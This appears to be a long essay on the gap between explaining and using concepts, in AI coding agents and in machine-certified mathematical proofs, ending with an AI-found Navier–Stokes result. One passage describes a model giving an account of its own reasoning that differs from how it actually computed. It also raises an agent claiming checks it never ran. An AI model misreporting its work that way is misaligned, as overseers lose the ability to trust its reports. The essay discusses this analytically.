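In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues explain why a test that works for people may fail for machines. They represent a way of understanding a concept as a function *f*, which marks every possible definition or example as right or wrong, and write *f\** for the correct function. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake when writing one. An examiner can therefore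 pick a small set of questions, a "keystone", that nobody with one of these misunderstandings answers entirely correctly. If a person's *f* agrees with *f\** on the keystone, it agrees everywhere.

This reasoning depends on the range of possible misunderstandings. If a machine can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, its *f* may agree with *f\** on the whole keystone and differ elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a good definition is strong evidence that a person understands a concept, because people who don't understand it rarely define it well. It is weaker evidence about a machine if machines often define concepts that they cannot use.

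The seven models in the experiment, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often defined a concept correctly but failed to use it. They correctly defined 94.2% of the concepts, which came from literature, game theory and psychology. When tested on the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time when they had to produce an example, and 40% of the time when they had to edit one. They also got about 28% of the yes-or-no questions on recognising examples wrong. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the raw figure so that guessing would score 1. In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

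Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, made its later answers only slightly more reliable. But the researchers did not give people the same tasks. They judged from examples of the failures that people who understood the concepts would not fail in the same way. People who can define a concept could also fail some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

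These failure rates are no guide to the models of late 2026. Even among older models, the results were mixed. When judging its own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on another test, where each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded the answers. Newer models are far better at acting on what they work out. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover by playing. The score doesn't measure whether Astra can explain the games, so it can't be used to judge whether a model's ability to explain something still differs from its ability to use it. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on any particular model, and it is a reason to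 test directly whether an agent can change a program instead of inferring that it can from a good explanation.

### Changes a maintainer would accept

Most coding tests check only whether a program runs correctly. FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) announced in *Introducing FrontierCode*, instead tests whether the maintainer who decides what goes into a project would accept the change. For the second version, which appeared in October 2026, Cognition had more than 20 experienced open-source developers write tasks based on projects they maintain. Each developer spent over 40 hours per task.

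The developers also wrote the marking criteria, which cover design as well as correctness. Some criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a request mentions a fault in one part of a program and a parallel part has the same fault, a thorough agent fixes both. In the library example, it would correct the overdue report and notice the same problem in the fines. Such a fix is close to what Naur meant by a change that fits the program's theory.

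At its release, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on FrontierCode 2.0, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November and that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%, although Carbon ran at a lower effort setting. Running Fable at its highest setting cost an average of $44.70 per task and gave a lower score than the setting below it, so more computation does not reliably make up for whatever the model lacks. Snorkel AI reports that the best models fail more than 65% of the tasks in its own test of senior-level programming when they are judged on taste as well as correctness.

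A change that fails any essential criterion gets zero, and every other change gets a weighted share of the marks. The 49.1% score is an average of these marks, not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. A model could average 49% by earning 98% on half the tasks and nothing on the rest, or by earning 49% on every task.

Cognition reports no score for human programmers, who might not do very well either. It built the tasks from changes that the projects had accepted, but careful checking often found subtle problems in them. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the merged change. Maintainers evidently apply a lower standard in everyday work than this test does.

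The size of the change seems to matter. In version 2.0, the model solutions alter 89% more lines than in version 1.1, and the marking is stricter. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the Chinese model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, widening the gap between them from about 10 points to about 28. This would make sense if large changes require much more knowledge of how a program fits together than small ones do, but the stricter marking could have had the same effect. The best agents meet Naur's criterion of adapting a program to new demands some of the time, and far more often than random patches would.

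### Where an agent keeps its theory

An agent may not keep what it works out about a program for long. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, notes that the model doesn't change while someone works with it. He infers that, on Naur's view, the model cannot learn the theory of a program, so the programmer has to hold all of it. This inference is too hasty, because the model also works from the text in its context window (everything it can take into account at one time), and that text changes. Goedecke thinks that agents use this text to build local theories that are good enough for the task at hand, then have to rebuild them from nothing in the next session. He calls it "kind of a minor miracle" that they do so well under this handicap.

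Monperrus starts from the same fact and reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Burke's, that the theory has to live mainly in the code.

The library example shows where each of them is right. Suppose the librarians explain their rules to an agent in one long session. It writes a function called *returnable_days* for the fines and the overdue report, and another called *days_outside* for the insurer. A month later they start a new session and ask for a reminder to go out four days before a book is due. The new agent has never seen their explanation, but it can tell from the function names and tests which days to count. It can rebuild as much of the theory as it needs in seconds, and Monperrus is right that the code contained it.

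The library then installs a book drop, a slot in the wall where people can return books at any hour, and the librarians ask for it to be added to the branch's web page, without mentioning fines. But closure days didn't count towards fines because nobody could return a book on them, and the book drop has changed that. A programmer with the theory would ask whether closure days should now count. The tests give an agent no reason to ask, because the one that checks that a closed day adds nothing to a fine still passes, and would fail if somebody changed the rule. The name *returnable_days* contains a hint, but the agent has to connect it with a request about a web page. An agent that still had the librarians' explanation in its context window would be more likely to make the connection.

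So even where the code records a reason, the record alone is not enough to bring it to mind when a request seems unrelated. Naur would have expected this, since he thought a theory depended on seeing resemblances. Monperrus's data also show that much of the checking is optional. His agents had written every line of 41 of his projects, and 33 of these had no tests, so only using them could reveal that something in them had become false.

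Burke's remedy is to write the explanation, code and tests in a single file, so that an agent can hardly read one without the others. He takes the idea from Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who believed, unlike Naur, that good prose could convey a program's theory. Burke has built working tools for this but has not yet tested whether agents do better with them.

Agents are also losing less information during long tasks. Until recently, when a context window filled up, the system compressed the work so far into a summary, which could leave out why a repair had failed or how a component worked. OpenAI says that in Codex, its programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can now keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. With this feature, which OpenAI introduced as experimental, an agent could look up what the librarians had told it earlier in a long project,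 but it would still have to infer that a request about a book drop called for a search about fines.

### What an agent can pass on

An agent that understands a program could help a programmer who doesn't by advising her at any hour, much as group A advised group B in Naur's story of the compiler. But group B could trust its advisers, who had built the compiler and made it work very well. A programmer without a theory of her program has little basis for telling an agent's bad advice from its good advice when it gives both in the same confident tone.

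Goedecke's experience suggests how much a programmer's mental model of the system matters. He estimates that he rejects about 80% of what his agents produce after a quick look, because it doesn't fit his mental model. He examines the rest carefully and uses about half of it, or a tenth of the total. These are rough figures from one programmer, and he may reject less as AI models improve. But someone with no mental model of the system could not have made most of these rejections. Goedecke admits that his is less detailed than when he wrote every line himself, but he still relies on it almost constantly.

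The agent's explanations cannot fully replace such a theory, partly because they may not match how the agent produced the work. If an agent is asked in a new session why it stored the loan date, it has only the files and perhaps some notes to go on. It infers a likely reason, as a stranger would, even if its answer begins "I chose this because".

A model can be wrong about how it reached an answer, even one it has just given. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The method it had learned to describe was different from the one it had learned to use, presumably because the explanations in its training data came from people.

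The model's explanation still described a correct method of addition. Similarly, if an agent says that the fines leave out closure days because borrowers couldn't return books then, the librarians can confirm this whether or not the reason played any part in writing the code. But it is risky to treat the explanation as a record of what the agent considered. If the agent adds that it made sure the insurer's report would not change, it is better to check the log of its commands to see whether it ever opened that report.

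## Proofs that establish a theorem without explaining it

A mathematician can be certain of a theorem without being able to say why its proof works, as with Zagier's one-sentence proof about sums of two squares. Since the 1970s, when a computer first helped to prove a famous theorem, mathematicians and philosophers have argued about how much a proof is worth if nobody understands it.

### Naur's three abilities applied to a proof

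Naur's criteria for having the theory of a program also apply to proofs. A reader who understands a proof can say what it is about, explain why each step is there, and adapt the method to a new problem. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number shows the difference that understanding makes.

If you multiply the primes in any finite list together and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so none of them is a factor. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so some prime is missing from the list. A reader who understands this knows that the proof shows the list is incomplete and that the new number need not be prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. She also knows that adding 1 is what stops the listed primes from dividing the result.

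Suppose she now wants to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do. She can multiply 4 by all the listed primes of this kind and subtract 1. The result leaves remainder 3. A product of primes that all leave remainder 1 would also leave remainder 1, so at least one prime factor of the result leaves remainder 3, and again it can't be on the list. The same method fails for primes that leave remainder 1. Starting with 5, she could try 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave remainder 3. Someone who had only checked Euclid's proof line by line might not see why one adaptation works and the other doesn't.

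Unlike programs, proofs do not have to be updated when the world changes. Euclid's theorem is as true now as it was in 300 BC. A theorem that nobody understands is still proved, and people can still use it in other proofs. Mathematicians therefore need understanding less for maintaining old results than for finding new ones.

Formal proofs are a partial exception because they are also code. A proof in Lean depends on definitions and results in a shared library. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) points out that every definition in such a library has to fit exactly with the rest. If the library changes, somebody may have to repair the proof, even though the theorem hasn't changed.

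### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe theorems by discussing and using their proofs, rather than by following long chains of formal logic. Someone with a new proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates a draft and submits it to a journal. Readers who find it convincing put it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. As they do this, they find errors and grow more confident in the theorem. Two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, once announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group's proof supported the Americans.

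De Millo and colleagues attacked program verification, the formal proof that a program meets its specification. They argued that nobody reads other people's verifications or explains them to a friend on a napkin, so people can't come to believe them as they do ordinary proofs. They also predicted that no automatic verifier would ever pass a large, real program. Lipton (2019) recalled in *A Polemical Overreach?* that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a volume of classics, one of his colleagues complained of its "polemical overreach".

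The prediction was too pessimistic. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, cite a formally verified compiler and a verified operating-system kernel, the core that controls the hardware. People can trust a proof they haven't read if they trust the software that checked it. But the social process that De Millo and colleagues described also spreads understanding, and checking a proof with software doesn't. To understand a proof, readers still have to put the argument in their own terms and find out what else it can be used for.

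### The four-colour theorem

On any flat map, four colours are enough to give neighbouring countries different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest such map. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, one could shrink that country to nothing and colour the smaller map with four colours. The three neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving one for the removed country, so the original map would not need five.

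Other arrangements of countries are much harder to rule out. Appel and Haken listed 1,936 arrangements, and the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that it could contain none of them, which took thousands of hours of computing, according to Yu and Jia.

Anyone could rerun the computer's cases in the proof of the four color theorem, but no mathematician could realistically read through them all (Enayat, 2026, *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*). In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this challenged the usual idea of what kind of knowledge a proof gives, because accepting the theorem meant relying partly on something like an experiment.

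In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston thought that people had objected to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem mainly because they wanted to understand the theorem as well as know that it was true, and that few of them doubted it. He compared them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they didn't want the list. Thurston argued that mathematicians' real product is human understanding, and that proofs are one way of passing it on.

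William Thurston thought mathematical knowledge was mainly in the minds of the people working on a topic, and that documents were secondary, at least in the geometric fields he knew best. Naur described the theory of a program in much the same way. Thurston said one specialist could often explain a major new proof to another in minutes, while a talk took an hour and the paper took hours or even days to read.

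Early in his career, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations (ways of dividing a space into layers) so quickly that other mathematicians began leaving the field. He published the most important results, but in a style that assumed a background few readers had. By 1994 he believed that hardly anyone understood the subject as well as people had in its heyday. The theorems remained true, but much of the understanding of the subject had been lost, much as the understanding of a program is lost when its team breaks up.

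This is one man's recollection, and he also attributes the exodus to mathematicians wanting credit for theorems of their own. He also had his own work to defend. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his geometrization conjecture, about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote Thurston's essay often forget this context, and that he never fully published his proof. In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn objected that he had steered the discussion away from the need for reliable written proofs. They had a point, because someone outside Thurston's circle could not ask him to fill every gap, and needed a written proof to tell a sound argument from a mistaken one. Thurston wanted proofs to be careful and clear, so he didn't think understanding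 could replace correctness.

### Rav's oracle

In 1999 Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical statement. Logicians have proved that no such machine can exist, but Rav asked what mathematicians would lose by having one. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could give them up and spend their time on conjectures. Rav thought this would be the end of mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts largely while searching for proofs.

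Mathematicians' behaviour supports him, since they look for new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes, and by 1979 De Millo and colleagues counted more than fifty. Enayat explains that a second proof may remove an unnecessary condition, connect two fields or introduce a technique that works elsewhere.

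Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, makes a similar point about Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. Number theorists value the proof mainly for its ideas about modularity, which now organise much of their subject. If a machine had produced a correct but incomprehensible proof in 1990, they would have known the theorem was true but would still have had to discover those ideas.

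Rav may have underestimated how much people could learn from "true" and "false". A mathematician could ask PYTHIAGORA whether a theorem still holds without one of its conditions, or which of ten possible intermediate results are true, and the pattern of answers might suggest an explanation. But she would have to want an explanation and work it out herself. AI systems now produce whole proofs, with intermediate results and analogies, which give her more to work with than PYTHIAGORA would. Enayat nonetheless expects certified proofs to become abundant while human understanding falls behind.

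### The Standard View

Mathematicians agree remarkably well about which proofs are correct, even though almost all published proofs are informal and many contain small mistakes. On what philosophers call the Standard View, an informal proof is correct if people could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) quotes Jeremy Avigad, one of the view's leading defenders, who argues that when mathematicians judge a proof correct, they are in effect judging that a formal proof exists, whether or not they think of it that way. He accepts that producing the formal proof may involve filling gaps and correcting errors, and that mathematicians value proofs for more than correctness.

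DeDeo and Duede point out that a formal proof of a theorem doesn't necessarily validate an informal proof of the same theorem. They give a faulty version of Euclid's proof, which assumes that some number N is the largest prime and takes M to be the product of all the numbers up to N, plus 1. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is supposedly a prime larger than N, which is a contradiction. But M need not be prime. If N is 5, then M is 121, or 11 × 11. Lean can check a correct proof that there is no largest prime, but this doesn't make the faulty argument correct. A formal proof supports a particular informal proof only if it follows the same reasoning, and people have to judge whether it does.

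That judgement is harder when a machine wrote the formal proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has produced valid Lean proofs of Euclid's theorem, but DeDeo and Duede could see no clear match between the proofs' steps and those a person might take.

### Formal correctness and the value of a proof

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value. They count a proof as formally correct if people could turn it into a formal proof, and as having epistemic value if it is well suited to the purposes proofs serve in mathematics.

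Weatherall and Wolfson say formal correctness is not enough because a correct proof may establish something uninteresting, or may not help anyone understand the subject. A proof assistant can certify that 7,413 + 2,288 = 9,701, for example, but the result is of no interest to mathematicians. They go too far, though, when they say that proofs no human can understand contribute nothing to what mathematicians do. In the same passage, they allow that merely knowing a theorem is true can help people prove others. In 1993, Neil Robertson, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas used the four-colour theorem to prove a new case of Hadwiger's conjecture, a more general claim about colouring networks, without needing to know why four colours are enough.

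The claim that formal correctness isn't necessary is more surprising. Weatherall and Wolfson support it by arguing that no single formal system is enough for all of mathematics. For example, Gerhard Gentzen's proof that the usual axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction uses a principle that can't be proved from those axioms. They don't present an accepted proof that nobody could formalise in any system, because they think logicians could probably invent a suitable system for any proof that mathematicians accepted. Their argument counts against making one formal system the standard, but the Standard View doesn't have to rely on a single system.

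They also point out that mathematicians accept new results without formal proofs and almost never settle disputes by writing them. This is true of past practice, although Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing is an important exception. The referees could not fully certify the proof, and Hales and others then produced a formal one.

Finally, they argue that faulty proofs can be very valuable. In the papers that founded algebraic topology, Henri Poincaré wrongly claimed that an algebraic test was enough to identify the three-dimensional sphere, which is the surface of a ball in four dimensions. He later found a different space that passes the test, and this led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which topologists worked on for about a century. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in his system as the last volume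 of his work was about to appear. Logicians learned a great deal from trying to avoid the contradiction.

In both cases, much of the progress came from discovering what was wrong. Frege's derivation gave nobody a good reason to believe its conclusions, and Weatherall and Wolfson accept that justification ultimately requires correct arguments. Alfred Kempe's failed proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, is a better example for them. Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later, but he used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough, and Appel and Haken later built on it too. Readers who understood Kempe's argument had learned something useful even though it didn't prove his theorem. People can therefore get some value from an attempted proof that isn't formally correct, but these examples don't show that such a proof can justify a theorem.

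Weatherall and Wolfson regard formal logic as a mathematical model of how mathematicians reason. When Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newton's predictions, the theory was at fault. Similarly, they say, if mathematicians came to accept a proof that no known system could express, logicians should look for a new system. Avigad's *Mathematics and language* (2015) describes formal languages as informative models of informal mathematical language, so he and his critics may disagree less than it seems.

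### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof assistant can check that a theorem follows from the definitions it is given, but not that those definitions are what people intended. DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt to prove quadratic reciprocity in the proof assistant Isabelle. The attempt used a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied, so the proof was valid but established nothing about the actual primes.

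This kind of mistake is easy to make. The first row of the table gives a correct definition, and each of the other rows leaves out part of it. The numbers are positive whole numbers.

| Definition: p is prime if... | Primes up to 10 | Every prime above 2 is odd | For every n, some prime is larger than n | No prime is a square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p > 1 and every divisor of p is 1 or p | 2, 3, 5, 7 | True | True | True |
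| p > 1 and every divisor of p is p | None | True | False | True |
| every divisor of p is 1 or p | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | True | True | False |

Under the second definition no number is prime, because 1 divides every number. Any statement that begins "every prime" is true, since there are no primes to contradict it. One could prove that every prime is odd and also that every prime is even. Trying to prove that for every n there is a larger prime would expose the mistake, but the English sentence "there is no largest prime" would remain true, because there would be no primes. The mistake in the third definition is harder to catch because it affects only the number 1.

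People look for such mistakes by testing definitions on examples, as programmers test code. Checking whether 7 is prime would reveal the error in the second definition, but the error in the third would show up only when someone tried 1. Sidharth Hariharan, who helps lead a project to formalise results about sphere packing, told DeDeo and Duede that such testing is "certainly not foolproof". Formal proofs also spell out many intermediate claims that people can read, which can help them find mistakes. The formal version of one recent proof has at least 910 separately stated definitions and results, compared with 17 labelled statements in the original paper.

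A verified program has the same problem. De Millo and colleagues pointed out that people start with an informal idea of what they want from a program, somebody has to turn that idea into a formal specification, and no formal proof can show that they did so correctly. For example, a proof that the library's overdue report lists exactly the loans made more than 14 days ago would not reveal that the specification omits the rule about closure days.

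The problem is usually worse for programs. The definition of a prime number fits on one line, and the many mathematicians who have used it would notice if it caused trouble. Specifications for real software can be enormous and keep changing. De Millo and colleagues cite the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A person checking a specification for it has to know how the railway pays its staff as well as how to read formal logic.

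### Whether understanding followed certification

Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem half a century ago. Later researchers reduced the list of arrangements to 633, and Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in 2005. Yet, as Srivastava notes, people are still looking for a proof that explains why four colours suffice. Mathematicians understand the overall strategy and can easily explain the case of a country with three neighbours. But their best general answer to why every arrangement on the list can be ruled out is still that a computer checked them all.

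The Kepler conjecture, which Johannes Kepler asserted in 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/(3√2) of it, or about 74%. Avigad (2023), in *Varieties of mathematical understanding*, outlines the proof that Hales announced in 1998. Hales showed that any better packing would have to contain a finite cluster of spheres with certain properties. A computer listed the possible structures of such clusters, and further calculations showed that none of them could exist. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of argument plus the computer code.

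Hales started the Flyspeck project to remove doubts about his proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the project completed a formal proof in 2014. Yu and Jia estimate that the formal proof has roughly half a million lines of code, which expand into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. At their suggested pace of a thousand steps an hour, reading 300 million steps would take one person 150 years of full-time work. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) argues that even verifying every step of a long computer proof isn't enough to understand it as a whole.

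A colleague of Avigad's told him, admittedly exaggerating, that traditional mathematicians considered Hales's proof "nothing like solving the conjecture" and would see Flyspeck as computer science. These mathematicians want a conceptual explanation, which long calculations don't give them.

Avigad replies that there may be more than one kind of mathematical understanding. Mathematicians developed conceptual proofs to make the most of limited human memory and attention, and computers give them a new resource. Standards for understanding have also changed before. Isaac Newton was willing to use algebra to find solutions but didn't think anyone properly understood a solution until it was in geometric form. Few mathematicians would insist on that today, and Avigad thinks mathematicians may one day accept computational methods as part of understanding too.

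One of his examples is a conjecture by Ott-Heinrich Keller. If equal squares fill the plane without gaps or overlaps, at least two of them must share a whole edge, and Keller conjectured that the same holds for cubes and their faces in every dimension. The conjecture is true up to dimension 7 and false from dimension 8 on. To settle dimension 7, researchers reduced the question to whether a network with 12⁷ points, almost 36 million, contains a certain pattern. They then used a computer to prove that it doesn't.

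The people who did this could say what the search was about, justify the shortcuts that made it feasible and adapt their methods to other problems. By Naur's criteria they understood their method, which supports Avigad. But the search alone doesn't explain why the conjecture first fails in dimension 8 rather than 7. Avigad's case is also stronger for the methods people devise for such computations than for the formal proofs that certify the results. Few people could learn much from Flyspeck's elementary steps, but people can understand and use Hales's idea of reducing the problem to finite clusters. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that there may be other kinds of understanding, but they point out that this doesn't make formal correctness sufficient for a proof to be valuable.

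In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), Avigad complains that the race to prove famous conjectures with language models is crowding out other uses of computers. He would like mathematicians to put more effort into using computers to find patterns and interesting objects, which could give people new things to understand as well as new theorems.

Mathematicians came to understand sphere packing better after Flyspeck, but through separate work. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved which packing is densest in eight dimensions. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown in 2003 that a function with certain properties would set an upper limit on the density, and she used ideas from number theory to find the right function. Within a week of her announcement, she and four colleagues had extended the method to 24 dimensions. Mathematicians admired the short proof and its connections with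 other fields. But the method doesn't explain Kepler's case, because the limits it has produced in three dimensions are too high.

Viazovska, Hariharan and others later began formalising the eight-dimensional proof in Lean. In February 2026, AI tools from Math, Inc. unexpectedly completed the formalisation. DeDeo and Duede quote Avigad, who called the formal proof on its own "close to worthless" because nobody had doubted the theorem. The participants had wanted to understand the mathematics better by working through it and to build a library that others could use.

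## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

Mathematicians understood the eight-dimensional sphere-packing proof years before AI tools finished formalising it. By contrast, when OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that its AI agents had settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, a proof assistant had already accepted the proof, but nobody had publicly claimed to have read it in full.

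### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0.

The velocity u and pressure p vary with position and time. The first two terms together give the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, ∇p is the effect of differences in pressure, νΔu is the effect of viscosity (internal friction), and f is any external force, such as stirring. The second equation means that each piece of fluid keeps its volume.

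Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid motion that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. "Smooth" means that the velocity and all its rates of change vary without jumps. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official statement allows four answers. In A and B, the motion always stays smooth when there is no external force. In C and D, some smooth starting motion and smooth force lead to a breakdown, in infinite space (C) or in a space that repeats like wallpaper (D). *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's agents proved C and D. In their solution, the fluid starts at rest and its energy stays finite.

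It is easy to invent a flow that develops a singularity and then use the equations to work out the force that would produce it. But that force normally becomes infinite too. The agents had to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscous terms all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

Their flow is a vortex that spirals inwards. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) gives the rate at which its core shrinks. Each time the time left before blow-up falls to a hundredth, the core becomes roughly ten times narrower and shorter, so its volume falls to about a thousandth, and the fluid in it moves about ten times faster. Kinetic energy is proportional to the volume times the square of the speed, so the core's energy falls to about a tenth even though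 its speed grows without limit. The exact rates differ slightly, and the core narrows a little faster than it shortens, which produces a shape that OpenAI compares to spaghetti.

The vortex alone would still need an infinite force, because in a ring-shaped region around the core it doesn't carry momentum inwards or outwards at the rate the equations require. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) explains how the construction makes up the difference with small, rapid ripples called pulses. A ripple can carry momentum even when its velocity averages zero, because the flow of momentum depends on products of velocities. Similarly, cos x averages 0 but cos² x averages ½. The surrounding flow amplifies each pulse, then viscosity damps it. Further rounds of corrections remove the remaining difference, until the force is smooth even at the moment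 of the singularity.

### 88 hours and 616,274 lines

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as much more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Its staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, collected the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a formal version in Lean. To solve the problem, the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, or almost 800 million tokens for each page of the 166-page manuscript.

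Reports often give the length of the Lean version as 616,000 lines, a figure not in OpenAI's announcement. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) takes it from an audit by Priya Raman, who counted 616,274 lines. She published the audit in the Stanford Tech Review, which is not affiliated with the university. OpenAI named the collection of files "NavierStokesAndEuler", so the count may include its separate result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. If all the lines belong to the Navier–Stokes proof, there are about 3,700 for each page of the manuscript.

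People can trust the theorem without reading all those lines. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes, they still have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem, but they need to read only the final statement and the definitions it uses. Gamburd reprints 24 lines that include the statement and proof of answer D, though the proof relies on the rest of the code. He also cites a report of 17 September by Santibañez-Leal, who rebuilt the formal proof and checked which axioms it used. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, was struck that OpenAI had released the formal proof together with the ordinary one. The formal version of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture came sixteen years after the original.

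### The half-hour telephone call

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published results that he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had obtained with a great deal of help from AI. They proved that smooth forces can produce singularities in three related sets of equations, including the Euler equations. They extended a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed with pencil and paper. It combines infinitely many layers of flow, none of which has a singularity by itself, into a flow that has one. The method had previously needed a rough force.

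This proof was no easier to read at first. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster calling the first machine-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read" and one of the published papers "AI slop". But he explained the main ideas to Terence Tao, a leading expert on such equations, in half an hour by telephone. Gamburd reports that Tao found the call "a refreshing change" from communicating through AI. As Thurston would have expected, Tao learned the main ideas from a person before there was a readable paper.

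The call is good evidence that Buckmaster understood the strategy. It is weaker evidence that he understood the details, because half an hour was hardly enough to cover them and Tao needed less explanation than most listeners would. OpenAI's announcement describes the vortex and mentions the cancellation but doesn't explain how the agents achieved it.

Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about whether his and Alpöge's use of OpenAI's products could have helped its model. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The dispute matters here because, if the agents followed the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa method, some people already understood the main idea of the agents' proof. On the day of the announcement, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described OpenAI's method as similar to Buckmaster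 and Alpöge's, while Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. Lei and Ren's later account supports Altman on the central step. The earlier constructions build finer and finer layers, each amplified by the flow already in place. The pulses in OpenAI's proof instead supply momentum that a collapsing vortex lacks. Someone who knew the earlier constructions well would still have had to learn how the pulses work.

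### Gamburd's three centuries

Gamburd distinguishes a certificate, which makes a theorem certain, from a demonstration, which lets somebody see why it is true. He argues that for three centuries some mathematician understood every theorem that mathematics certified, because people could only make a theorem certain by convincing a human mind. He says the Navier–Stokes proof of 8 September, with its 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, opened a gap between certification and understanding.

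Gamburd calls a theorem "revealed" if it is certifiably true but the people who believe it cannot understand it and rely on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it. He compares these theorems to medieval articles of faith. Mathematicians already rely on many results they haven't checked, but he likens those to promissory notes, because anyone with the training could ask to see the proof. He accepts that people can presumably read OpenAI's manuscript. He is more worried about proofs too long or tangled for anyone to follow in a lifetime, which he expects AI systems to produce soon because training rewards a proof that passes the checker whether or not a person could read it. Short proofs can be opaque too. Gamburd cites a 1993 result by William McCune, whose program proved in thirty lines that a single axiom is enough to define a group, a basic structure in algebra. The mathematician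 Akshay Venkatesh found that no two consecutive lines of the proof could be followed.

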